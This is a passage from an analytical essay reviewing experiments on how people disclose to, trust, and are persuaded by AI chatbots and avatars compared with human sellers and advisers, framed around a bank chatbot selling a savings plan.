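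Designers can encourage these confidences by having a machine reveal something about itself first, as with My Secret Pal, the imaginary doll. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises experiments in which people revealed more about themselves after a chatbot did this, although the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's remark seemed relevant and appropriate.

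Whether people speak or type can affect what they are willing to tell a machine. In the field experiment in *Trusting in Machines*, researchers randomly assigned more than 300 people to talk or type to a phone chatbot, which talked or typed back. Those who talked were more willing to share personal information such as their location and credit card details. Hearing the chatbot's voice made no difference to this, and did not make the chatbot seem more human. The researchers had predicted that speaking would loosen people's self-control. If that explains the result, people can let their guard down with a machine without thinking more highly of it.

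### Telling a machine more

Long before chatbots, researchers noticed that people admit more to a computer than to an interviewer. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes the most careful test of why. It used a virtual interviewer called SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who asks about a person's health and mood, nods, and says she is sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told some of the 239 adult participants that she was fully automatic, and the others that a colleague in another room was watching and operating her. Whichever they were told, a human operated her in some sessions and a computer did in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of participants' beliefs from the effect of who or what was actually operating her.

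Gratch and colleagues analyzed 154 participants after excluding sessions that had gone wrong and people who had not believed what they were told. Participants who believed they were alone with a computer were less afraid of being judged than those who believed a human was operating it, scoring 16.5 on average against 18.6. They also made slightly less effort to look good, scoring 56.3 against 59.8, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Whether a human was really operating the interviewer made no difference to either score.

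These scores come from questionnaires about how people felt. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) adds some evidence about behaviour. In videos of the participants, their faces showed more intense sadness when they thought that only a computer was present. Abrams also mentions that a human researcher analysed the videos afterwards, although participants had opened up because nobody seemed to be listening. Users of commercial chatbots can be in the same position, usually without a research ethics board to protect them.

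The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of machines, because an unseen stranger listening from the next room is more unsettling than an ordinary doctor. One participant complained about the unseen listener. The effect may also have little to do with machines. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey method in which people wrote their answers on paper and sealed them in an envelope, so that the interviewer in front of them never saw the answers. This also made people more honest, because they had no audience rather than because they trusted the envelope.

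*Do You Mind if I Ask You a Personal Question?* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that customers disclosed more sensitive information to AI than to humans because they believed that AI cannot judge them. Kim described one such experiment to the University of Technology Sydney, which reports that participants imagined seeing a doctor about a urinary tract infection and decided how much to reveal in answer to the doctor's questions. Half had a human doctor and half an AI doctor. Those with the AI doctor revealed more, including answers to embarrassing questions.

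Kim and colleagues found that people preferred to confide in a human instead when they expected emotional support, or when the listener was going to pass the information on to others. Humanlike features made people more afraid of being judged by the AI, so they revealed less that was embarrassing. But these features also made the AI seem more capable of empathy, so people revealed more when they were looking for support. This may be one reason disclosure experiments have conflicting results. For example, *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), an overview of research on conversational interfaces, cites a study in which people admitted shame more readily to a voice alone than to either an animated character or a human interviewer.

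### What a disclosure is worth to a persuader

Suppose the bank's customer tells the chatbot that their employer is laying people off and that one of their parents once lost a lot of money on shares. Both remarks would help someone sell the customer the five-year savings plan, even though neither is about the plan. The seller now knows to talk about guaranteed returns rather than growth. The seller also knows the customer is anxious, and can time the offer for the week when the layoffs reach the news.

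A broker has to get facts like these from someone who is already on guard, while a deployer may have collected them months earlier from a customer who thought they were just chatting. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs, contrasts this with a visit to the doctor, where strict confidentiality protects what the patient reveals. Commercial chatbots feed such details into the company's data systems.

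This is why disclosure should be treated separately from other forms of lowered guard. A customer who becomes suspicious of the chatbot can start checking its advice, but cannot take back what they have already told it. Someone other than the chatbot could also use that information to persuade them, such as a human broker who gets it from the bank.

A seller's gain in practice depends on how much better a tailored message sells than a general one, which the disclosure experiments did not measure. An honest adviser would also want to know about the layoffs, because someone who may soon lose their job probably shouldn't lock up their savings for five years. So customers who protect themselves from a bad adviser by keeping quiet also get worse advice from a good one.

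Some people have more to lose by not disclosing personal information. In the interviews with disabled users in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), six participants felt freer telling an AI assistant about a disability than telling a person, or found it took less effort. They pointed out that the assistant needs the information to help and that telling it has no social consequences. One was more willing to tell an AI than a rideshare driver about being blind or having low vision. Another was more cautious, but recognised that this was possible because they had a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreting service. For people without such help, confiding in a machine may be a sensible trade-off, even if they know that the company keeps the record.

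### Feeling exploited

Even when people tell a machine more, they may trust the company behind it less. Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli (2024), in *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust*, ran two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants in total. In one experiment, participants imagined phoning their bank about interest rates and telling either an AI or a human representative about their savings. Those who imagined the AI trusted the bank less, with an average rating of 5.07 against 5.60 for those who imagined the human.

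Lefkeli and colleagues attributed the difference to the audience participants imagined. Participants assumed the AI would pass their details on to more people, because they did not see it as a listener in its own right. The more people they pictured, the more exploited they felt and the less they trusted the brand. The effect was stronger among people who generally worried about privacy.

This result and that of the plane-ticket experiment can both hold, even though both concern financial details, because Sundar and Kim asked whether people would hand over the information, while Lefkeli and colleagues asked what people thought of the company after imagining they had done so. A customer can tell the chatbot everything and resent the bank for it, much as the Replika users confided in the chatbot while distrusting its owner. The kind of information also matters, since few people are embarrassed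 by their phone number or the size of their savings account. A listener who can't judge them therefore offers little relief, and they are free to think about where the data will go.

Most of this evidence comes from imagined conversations. Lefkeli and colleagues also placed Google advertisements for a fictitious financial adviser, inviting people to share their financial information with either human or AI experts. People clicked on the human version 1.97% of the times it appeared, and on the AI version 0.88% of the time. But the two versions received only 31 clicks in total, and people may avoid an AI adviser because they doubt its competence.

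The wariness was also easy to reduce with promises that a company can make whether or not it means to keep them. When participants imagined that the call was encrypted and that the company would not share the details, the gap in trust between the AI and the human representative shrank from 0.89 points to 0.43.

In another experiment, people read about a new dating app that would match them using their answers to 40 questions. Trust averaged 4.39 when a human expert did the matching, 3.27 when an algorithm did, and 4.48 when the algorithm came with a humanlike image, even though the image gave no information about who would see their answers. The image's advantage disappeared among participants who had first recalled a time when a company exploited them; they trusted all three versions about equally. The humanlike image thus made people less suspicious of the company, whereas in the research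 by Kim and colleagues humanlike features made people more afraid of being judged. A bank would therefore do best to use a plain machine when it wants embarrassing facts from its customers, and a humanlike one when it wants them to feel at ease with the bank.

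## The motives people attribute to human and machine sellers

People can confide in a chatbot and still suspect it of pushing a product. So the evidence on disclosure can't establish the argument's second premise, that machines arouse less suspicion than human sellers do. Testing that premise requires experiments in which a person and a machine try to sell the same thing.

### The same pitch from a person and a machine

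Customers generally respond better to human sales assistants than to AI ones, but *Something Smells Fishy* (Hwang, Lee and Yoon, 2025) reports an exception. Across five experiments, consumers found an obvious sales pitch more credible from an AI assistant than from a human one. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to a common belief that AI assistants are less likely to have hidden motives, which made consumers less suspicious. This belief is narrower than the machine heuristic, which also covers accuracy and security, so someone could expect an AI assistant to make mistakes and still see no reason why it would lie.

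The AI's advantage shrank when Hwang and colleagues linked the assistant to information about the company, which led consumers to think about the company's hidden motives. People apparently know that a company is behind the assistant but don't consider the company's motives until something reminds them. Similarly, Campbell and Kirmani's busy buyers overlooked a salesperson's motive unless it was obvious.

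*Something Smells Fishy* supports the premise directly because it concerns motives, not just trust in general. But a customer can find a message credible without buying anything. *AI vs. Human Streamers* (2026) reports two experiments that also asked about buying. They concern live shopping in China, where viewers order products while a presenter, called a streamer, demonstrates them on live video. Human streamers typically earn commissions and fixed fees, and they now compete with AI-generated streamers.

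In the first experiment, 200 people watched a 30-second clip promoting a drinking cup from an invented brand. Some saw a real streamer, and others saw a digital avatar of the same person, with the same clothes, gestures and script but a synthetic voice. In some versions, a three-yuan coupon and a countdown clock popped up in the middle of the demonstration.

Viewers rated the human streamer's intent to sell 0.79 points higher than the avatar's on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of perceived intent went with 0.40 points more suspicion, and each extra point of suspicion went with 0.55 points less purchase intention. The product of these three numbers, 0.17, is how many points of purchase intention the human lost through suspicion, compared with the avatar. The loss was 0.32 points with the coupon and clock on screen, and a statistically insignificant 0.03 points without them.

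The second experiment, with another 200 people, varied whose account the stream appeared on. Some participants saw "Da Fan's Daily Picks" and read that the streamer came from an independent agency, worked with several brands and earned commission. Others saw the flagship store of the cup's own brand and read that the streamer was an employee. On the commission-paid account, suspicion lowered purchase intention for the human streamer by 0.61 points relative to the avatar. On the brand's account, the difference was 0.11 points and not statistically significant.

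In both studies, the machine's advantage shrank once the company became visible, but the explanations differ. Hwang and colleagues think that a reminder of the company makes people more suspicious of the AI. *AI vs. Human Streamers* instead suggests that people become less suspicious of the human, since an employee who promotes the employer's cup is only doing a job. On either explanation, the bank's chatbot should benefit less from being a machine than an assistant with no visible owner would, because it appears in the bank's own app under the bank's logo.

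In these experiments, viewers answered questions about whether the streamer was trying to sell them the product and whether the stream had a commercial purpose. The true answers were the same for the avatar as for the human, so viewers who gave the avatar a lower score were mistaken. The argument about manipulation depends on this kind of error, and viewers made it even though the selling was as obvious as on a shopping channel.

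The size of the effect is less certain. The same questionnaire measured suspicion and purchase intention, so a viewer who just disliked the cup might have given worse answers on both. The avatar was also so lifelike that many viewers may not have been sure what they were watching. On a scale from 1 (definitely an AI) to 7 (definitely a human), viewers rated it 3.52 on average in the first experiment and 3.34 in the second. With about 50 people in each group, the brand-account comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

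### Unwelcome prices

A seller's motives matter more to customers when the offer is disappointing. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared how people respond to good and bad offers from AI and human agents. In one of its examples, an Uber customer rides downtown and then finds that the price of the return trip has tripled. People are more likely to accept a bad offer like this from an AI than from a person, and are more satisfied afterwards. When the offer is much better than expected, they respond more favourably to a person. The marketing newsletter Science Says (*Bad news?*) reports that in one of the five experiments, people were 2.6 times as likely to accept a disappointing price for a resold concert ticket from a bot as from a human.

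Garvey and colleagues explain both results by the weaker intentions that people attribute to machines. Customers don't see greed in the AI's tripled fare or kindness in its cheap one. They don't think the AI has a side, so it doesn't benefit from any belief that it is on theirs.

The same leniency may extend beyond prices. *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions* (Mazzù, Andria and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a human, because they saw the algorithm as less prejudiced.

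Garvey told the University of Kentucky that the work began with the question of whether people have a "blind spot" that leaves them open to exploitation when they negotiate with an AI. A company could exploit it by having software announce price rises and cancellations while staff hand out refunds and upgrades. Garvey and colleagues recommend roughly this approach to marketing managers, but they also ask whether it is right to use AI to get around customers' resistance to poor offers.

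Customers who accept such offers may not be making a mistake. They can see the price, and a tripled fare costs the same whoever quotes it. Someone who needs to get home but refuses the ride because the driver seems greedy may end up walking in the rain. Refusing still has some use, because sellers who expect customers to walk away from an outrageous price have a reason not to ask for it. If customers stop objecting when a machine sets the price, they could all end up paying more, even though accepting may be the right choice for each of them.

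People may also accept a machine's price because they trust its competence. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, describe experiments by Shen and Jin in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm than with a human. These consumers thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. An Uber customer might likewise assume that the software has measured demand across the city and that the fare is what a ride costs tonight. That customer is less guarded for a reason unrelated to greed, so a reminder that Uber profits from the fare might not change their mind.

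### When a person may collect the machine's share

Fu and colleagues also ran their own bargaining experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Over ten rounds, 78 participants bargained over how to split 100 points, either with each other or with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first player proposed a split. The second player could refuse and make a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, they made a final proposal. If the second player rejected the final proposal, neither player got anything. Points lost value with delay, and in the second stage they were worth only 60% of their original value to the first player and 40% to the second.

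One group of 26 people bargained with each other. Another 26 bargained with the AI and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. A third group of 26 also bargained with the AI, but with a 50% chance that their pay would depend on the points an AI had earned from a different participant. Fu and colleagues told this group only that their own pay might depend on the AI's earnings, and left them to infer that points they conceded to the AI could increase someone else's pay.

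| Opponent | Average first offer by human players | Share of unfair first offers that human players accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 points | 85.3% |
| AI, nobody collects its points | 38.2 points | 86.0% |
| AI, a person may collect its points | 38.3 points | 97.6% |

When nobody would receive the AI's points, participants accepted its unfair offers, those giving the second player fewer than 50 points, about as often as they accepted unfair offers from each other. This counts against the blind spot that Garvey and colleagues describe. If people attribute no greed to a machine, they have little reason to punish it, and these participants knew that refusing would take money from nobody. Refusing was also likely to lose them points, because the AI nearly always offered 40, and a player who refused could get at most 40 in the next stage, and only by claiming all 100 for themselves.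 Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans.

Participants became more lenient when a person might collect the AI's points. This seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' finding that reminding people of the company behind an AI revives suspicion. But in Osaka the person who might benefit was another participant, who had no influence over the AI's offer, so rejecting it would have hurt someone who wasn't responsible for it. A bank's managers, by contrast, decide what its chatbot recommends. People seem to care who made the decision as well as who profits from it. A company could exploit this by having its chatbot mention the charity that receives a share of each sale but not the managers who set the prices.

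The leniency may also have come from participants who misread the rule and thought the AI might be earning points for them personally, which gave them a selfish reason to accept whatever it proposed. The groups were small, and all their members were students.

The first offers show that people also feel they owe a machine less. Participants offered the AI about three and a half points less than they offered each other, and telling them that someone might collect the AI's points made no significant difference. This could help customers, since a person who finds it awkward to ask a friendly broker for a better interest rate may not feel awkward asking a chatbot.

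### Machines that seem to want something

If people think machines have no goals, this should also affect which arguments work when a machine makes them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, Kim and Duhachek (2020) tested this idea in several studies with 1,668 participants in total. They reasoned that people think more about how a machine carries out a task than about why it does so. AI messages were more appropriate and effective when they focused on how. For instance, a chatbot would have more success explaining how to transfer money into savings every payday than explaining why savings give a family security.

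This might make a hidden interest harder to notice. The bank's interest shows up in its reasons for recommending the five-year plan, and a customer who is busy following instructions on a screen has less cause to think about them. Kim and Duhachek studied whether people comply with messages, not whether they detect motives, so their results don't establish this.

In the 2020 research, the effect also depended on how far the AI could learn independently from its environment, because learning does not fit people's usual idea of a machine. Many customers have since used chatbots that remember and adapt to what users say, and these customers may find it easier to imagine such a machine pursuing a goal. The 2020 results may therefore overstate the difference today.

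A human appearance can also make a machine seem to have goals. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (Lee and Yi, 2025) reports five experiments on robots working as salesclerks. People thought a humanlike robot less sincere when it was trying to persuade them, and this affected their attitudes and behaviour. The effect depended on how much persuasion knowledge people generally bring to encounters with sellers. Lee and Yi thus found a drawback to a robot's social presence, the sense that one is dealing with a social being, whereas most earlier researchers had emphasised its benefits.

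A plain machine that praises a jacket seems to be running a program. A machine with a face and a friendly voice seems more like a clerk, and people know that clerks want to make a sale. This fits research by Nass and colleagues on social responses to computers, as well as Garvey and colleagues' finding that people see stronger intentions in a humanlike agent and therefore give it more credit for an unexpectedly good offer.

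But the dating-app experiment by Lefkeli and colleagues showed that a humanlike design doesn't always make people suspicious. Human features probably make it easier to attribute intentions to a machine, and people then judge from the situation whether those intentions are friendly or selfish. If so, a company would want to use a plain machine when pressing customers to buy and a humanlike one when giving them a free upgrade.

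### Customers who would not buy from a machine

A seller who seems to have no motives can still fail to sell anything. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive structured sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (INFORMS, 2019), a press release from the journal's publisher. Some of those called by a chatbot never learned that it was one. Others learned it at the start of the conversation, at the end, or after they had bought something.

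Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. For every 100 sales by an undisclosed chatbot, a chatbot that identified itself at the start made about 20, and an inexperienced worker made about 25.

Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, had shorter calls and bought less because they thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Neither reason concerns the company's profit. A customer who has decided that the caller doesn't understand savings has no need to wonder about its motives, so the result is compatible with people believing that machines are less likely to have hidden motives. But these customers hardly seem to have lowered their guard, since they gave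 the caller less time and money. If the product was poor, ending the call protected them as well as suspicion would have.

The telephone may have made the penalty larger, because the customers had not asked for a call and an announcement that the caller was a machine may have reminded them of nuisance calls. But the penalty also appears when people type to a chatbot. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with a sales chatbot that made no errors. When the chatbot disclosed that it was artificial, people trusted the company less, which made them less willing to buy. The disclosure lowered trust even when participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

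The chatbot performed equally well whether or not it identified itself, so poor performance can't explain this drop in trust. De Cicco and colleagues attribute it to speciesism, the belief that humans are superior to other species, extended here to machines. Trust fell mainly among people who scored high on this belief. The researchers also suggest that reminding people they are dealing with a machine brings to mind common worries about the technology, such as companies invading their privacy. If so, machines sometimes make people more suspicious of a company's motives, the opposite of what the second premise assumes.

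In De Cicco and colleagues' experiments, the loss of trust disappeared when the chatbot had a more sociable manner, whereas Lee and Yi's humanlike robots seemed less sincere. Both sets of experiments involved selling, so a sales pitch does not explain the difference. The chatbot had just reminded people that it was artificial, and its warmth may have offset their prejudice against machines. A robot salesclerk is visibly a machine from the start, so looking human may mainly have made its sales talk seem more calculated.

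Human streamers also outperformed AI streamers in real livestream sales. UBC Sauder's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans …yet* (2025) describes research on 328 products from a fashion retailer on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site. Human streamers promoted 74 of the products, AI streamers promoted 72, and the other 182 had no streamer. The researchers compared sales before and after the retailer introduced AI streamers. Human streamers raised sales significantly, but AI streamers did little better than no streamer. The retailer may have given its human streamers the more promising products, which the before-and-after comparison only partly corrects for.

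The researchers then tested different versions of an AI streamer with an online grocer. Letting the streamer answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. This was the only improvement that brought sales level with those of human streamers. A prize lottery raised revenue by 70%, while more humanlike voices and better visuals helped less. Answering questions about groceries would hardly have won viewers back if they had stayed away mainly because they suspected the streamer's motives.

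### Why the results differ

The studies ask different questions, which explains some of their disagreement.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | AI and human assistants making an obvious pitch | Credibility | AI |
| *AI vs. Human Streamers* | An avatar and a human with the same script | Suspicion and purchase intention | AI, under a hard sell or on a commission-paid account |
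| Garvey and colleagues | AI and human agents making a disappointing offer | Purchase likelihood and satisfaction | AI |
| Fu and colleagues | AI and human players making an unfair offer | Acceptance, with real money | Neither |
| Luo and colleagues | Chatbots that did or did not identify themselves | Purchases | Undisclosed chatbots |
| De Cicco and colleagues | Chatbots that did or did not identify themselves | Trust in the company and purchase intention | Undisclosed chatbots |
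| UBC Sauder | AI and human streamers with different abilities | Sales | Humans, until the AI could answer questions |

The difference between measuring what people say and measuring what they buy can't fully explain why machine sellers do well in some studies and badly in others. Most of the results in favour of machines do come from stated opinions and intentions, and people's stated intentions often differ from what they buy. But participants in the experiments by De Cicco and colleagues also only stated their intentions, and they responded badly to a disclosed machine. The AI streamers, meanwhile, sold as much as humans in a real shop once they could answer questions.

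The obviousness of a sales pitch can't explain on its own whether customers respond better to a machine or a human. It did matter in the livestream experiments, where the avatar had no measurable advantage until the coupon and countdown appeared. In ordinary service, customers have little to be suspicious about, so a human's warmth and understanding count for more. But a sales call from a financial company is about as obvious as a pitch can be, and disclosing that the caller was a chatbot drove customers away.

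Whether customers prefer a human broker or a chatbot can depend on what they have reason to doubt. A customer might give the broker 3 out of 10 for honesty and 8 for understanding their circumstances, and give the chatbot 6 for honesty and 5 for understanding. That customer would prefer the chatbot if they were mainly worried about honesty, and the broker if they were mainly worried about whether the adviser understood their problem. In the livestream experiments, both sellers used the same script to sell a drinking cup, so viewers had little reason to question either one's competence. People have far more reason to question a seller's competence when they are offered a financial product over the telephone. A viewer whose question goes unanswered doesn't have to guess about competence, because they have seen the seller fail to answer.

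Differences between types of product also support this explanation. Mazzù and colleagues compared AI recommendations with those of human experts. For products whose qualities buyers can check before purchase, people found the AI more transparent and credible and were more willing to follow its advice. There was no difference for products that buyers can judge only after using them. When the researchers described the human expert as highly experienced and reputable, the AI lost its advantage for the first type of product, and people preferred the human for the second.

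A customer can check a savings plan's interest rate in the contract before signing, but learns only later whether they regret locking the money away. Checking the rate also protects them less than it might seem to, because a seller can mislead with accurate figures by leaving out those of a better plan.

A machine can also lose its advantage on motives. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, reports a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to those recommended by a human. Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to an AI sales agent, but this finding runs against that interest. It goes further than the results of Hwang and colleagues, in which a reminder of the company only narrowed the gap. One possible reason is that people can imagine a broker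 earning a commission and also caring about the customer, but may not be able to think of any other motive for a machine once they learn it is there to make money.

On this evidence, customers are less suspicious of machines than of human sellers when the pitch is pushy and the machine's owner isn't apparent. The evidence is much weaker for machines that openly represent a company, such as the bank's chatbot and most customer-service bots. Less suspicion doesn't guarantee more sales, because customers may think a machine is honest but incompetent.

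Doubts about competence may fade as machines improve and people get used to them. Luo and colleagues found that customers who had used AI before reacted less badly to learning that the caller was a chatbot, and answering questions in real time was enough to close the sales gap in the grocer's livestreams. If these doubts fade while people still think machines have no selfish motives, machine sellers will lose their main handicap and keep their advantage. But familiarity may also reduce that advantage. *AI vs. Human Streamers* suggests that its results may partly reflect the novelty of AI streamers, and that experienced users may see less difference between an AI's motives and a human's. Researchers could test which belief changes faster by following the same viewers over many streams.

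## Calibrated and uncalibrated trust in automated advice

A customer who asks a bank's chatbot a question every week for a year, and gets correct answers about exchange rates, card limits and tax deadlines, has good reason to trust it more than on the first day. Then the customer asks what to do with some savings, and the bank gains more from one answer than from another. The year of correct answers is strong evidence that the chatbot is competent, but much weaker evidence about whose interests it serves, because hardly any of the earlier questions gave the bank a reason to slant the answer.

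### Performance, process and purpose

*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with how reliable a source is on the task at hand. Researchers developed the idea for pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who have to decide when to let a machine run and when to take over. The standard account, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), combines that research with work on trust between people.

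Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Trust can be about right on average but misplaced in particular cases. Lee and See therefore use two further measures. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between a capable machine and a poor one. Functional specificity is how far a person trusts particular functions separately instead of the system as a whole. People can be quite good at separating functions in this way. In experiments on process control, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A bank customer who did the same would trust the bank's chatbot on exchange rates and reserve judgement on savings plans.

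Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust. *Performance* is what the machine does and how well it has done it. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. *Purpose* is why someone built it. After a year of answers, the bank's customer knows something about performance but probably nothing about process. They could infer the purpose from the bank's logo at the top of the screen.

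Purpose is the basis of trust most relevant to a persuader's motives. Lee and See connect it with benevolence and an older question from persuasion research, whether a source has a motive to lie. Like Fogg, they hold that a machine embodies its designers' intentions.

Lee and See mostly had in mind machines with harmless purposes. An autopilot is built to fly a plane safely, so pilots who learn what its designers intended have a reason to trust it more. In one experiment, operators who had read what the automation was for had high trust in its purpose before they had seen it work. Lee and See expect that people who know the designer's intention will trust a machine to do what it was designed to do. By that reasoning, customers who know that a bank built a chatbot to sell five-year savings plans would trust it to sell those plans, but not necessarily to advise them well.

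People also infer from a system's good performance that its methods must be sound, and from sound methods that its designers must have meant well. This is sensible for an autopilot, but the last step is unsafe for a bank's chatbot, because a bank that wants to sell a poor plan also wants its chatbot to be right about exchange rates.

### Two kinds of error

Tseng and Fogg's gullibility and incredulity errors have counterparts in what people do with advice. Each is a probability:

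- *overreliance* = the probability that a person follows the advice, given that it is wrong;
- *underreliance* = the probability that a person rejects the advice, given that it is right.

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A customer who rejects 6 of the right answers has an underreliance rate of 10%, and if the same customer follows 30 of the wrong ones, the overreliance rate is 75%. The total number of answers followed, 84, doesn't reveal either rate. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) therefore warns against inferring calibration from how much people use a system. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, proposes the complementary measures, the share of correct output that users accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch.

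A person who rejects all automated advice never follows bad advice but also never benefits from good advice, like the customer who refuses every plan. A drop in reliance is therefore not an improvement in itself. Irlenbusch adds that people sometimes reject useful AI on principle, for instance because they think a person should make the decision, and it would be odd to count that as a miscalculation.

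*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A customer who trusts an excellent chatbot because it has a soothing voice would trust a terrible one with the same voice, so that trust is uncalibrated. Experimenters usually test calibration by changing how trustworthy a tool is and seeing whether users rely on it more or less. The article also notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, although the concepts differ. Most of the evidence is therefore about behavior, from which we have to infer what people think.

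Early automation researchers worried most about overreliance. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In laboratory studies, people detected almost all of an automated system's failures when monitoring it was their only job, but fewer when they also had other tasks. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. Similarly, Campbell and Kirmani's buyers were too busy to notice the clerk's motive.

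In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire with an alarm and artificial smoke while 26 people were taking part in what they thought was a different experiment. All 26 followed a robot's directions, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. They may have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. If so, they were trusting the people behind the robot more than the robot itself, and those people did mean them well.

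Checking a machine only occasionally can also be reasonable. Lee and See mention the suggestion that operators weigh the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. If they do, even optimal monitoring will miss some failures. But that calculation suits accidental failures. A deployer with something to sell can choose where its chatbot goes wrong, and it gains most by choosing places where customers have stopped checking.

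### Aversion and appreciation

Later researchers asked whether people generally prefer advice from algorithms or from other people, and two well-known papers seemed to give opposite answers. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises this as a tendency to discount an algorithm's advice after seeing the algorithm make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's.

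In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to explain why people sometimes prefer AI and sometimes resist it. Their meta-analysis combined 163 studies, with over 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). They found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to their individual circumstances. If either condition fails, people prefer a human. They tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

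Both conditions concern how well the adviser can do the job. A customer may think a chatbot compares interest rates better than any broker, regard the comparison as impersonal, and prefer the chatbot without considering who profits from its answer. The finding therefore explains a good deal about which adviser people choose, but very little about whether they are on their guard.

People also seem to favour AI more in their opinions than in their decisions. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that appreciation of AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis with a similar result. People preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no significant preference when they only had to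 evaluate it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives, as decisions in experiments often do.

The average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were less favourable than responses to humans by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to a human would be more favourable than one responding to an AI about 56% of the time. Because the average difference is so small, changing the task or the human adviser can easily reverse the result.

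The choice of human adviser matters as much as Tseng and Fogg's early evidence suggested. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a fake news article a human had written. The students relied more on advice from either ChatGPT or linguists than on advice from other students. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a random stranger may therefore show only that people prefer an adviser who seems knowledgeable.

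A newer meta-analysis, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the question of motives. It analysed 1,191 effect sizes from customer service research and separated competence from warmth, meaning traits that suggest good intentions. The paper's example of warmth is whether an agent recommends the best product or the most profitable one. Customers still tended to judge automated agents more negatively than humans, but the gap narrowed for tasks that might embarrass them or hurt their self-esteem. For those tasks, they judged automated agents to be just as competent.

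A low warmth score could mean that customers are suspicious of the machine, which would count against the premise that machines arouse less suspicion than people do. It could equally mean that customers see weaker intentions in machines, good or bad, as Garvey and colleagues found. The score fits both explanations because warmth also includes friendliness, and customers can find a ticket machine unfriendly without suspecting it of greed. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask customers directly whether they think the agent is working against them.

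### Advisers with a record

The studies above mostly record how people respond to a machine they have just met. Real users consult the same chatbot many times and can learn from experience, but research on human advisers suggests that they may not use that experience well. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 17,296 people who made an estimate, heard an adviser's and could then revise their own. On average, they moved 32% of the way toward the advice when a description suggested that the adviser was poor, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested that the adviser was good. In Lee and See's terms this is poor resolution, since a large difference in quality produced a fairly small difference in reliance. In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, the psychologist Joshua Zonca attributes this partly to an egocentric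 bias that keeps people from giving good advice the weight it deserves.

Those advisers could usually offer only a number, whereas a chatbot can also argue for its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on a conversational adviser changes with its track record.

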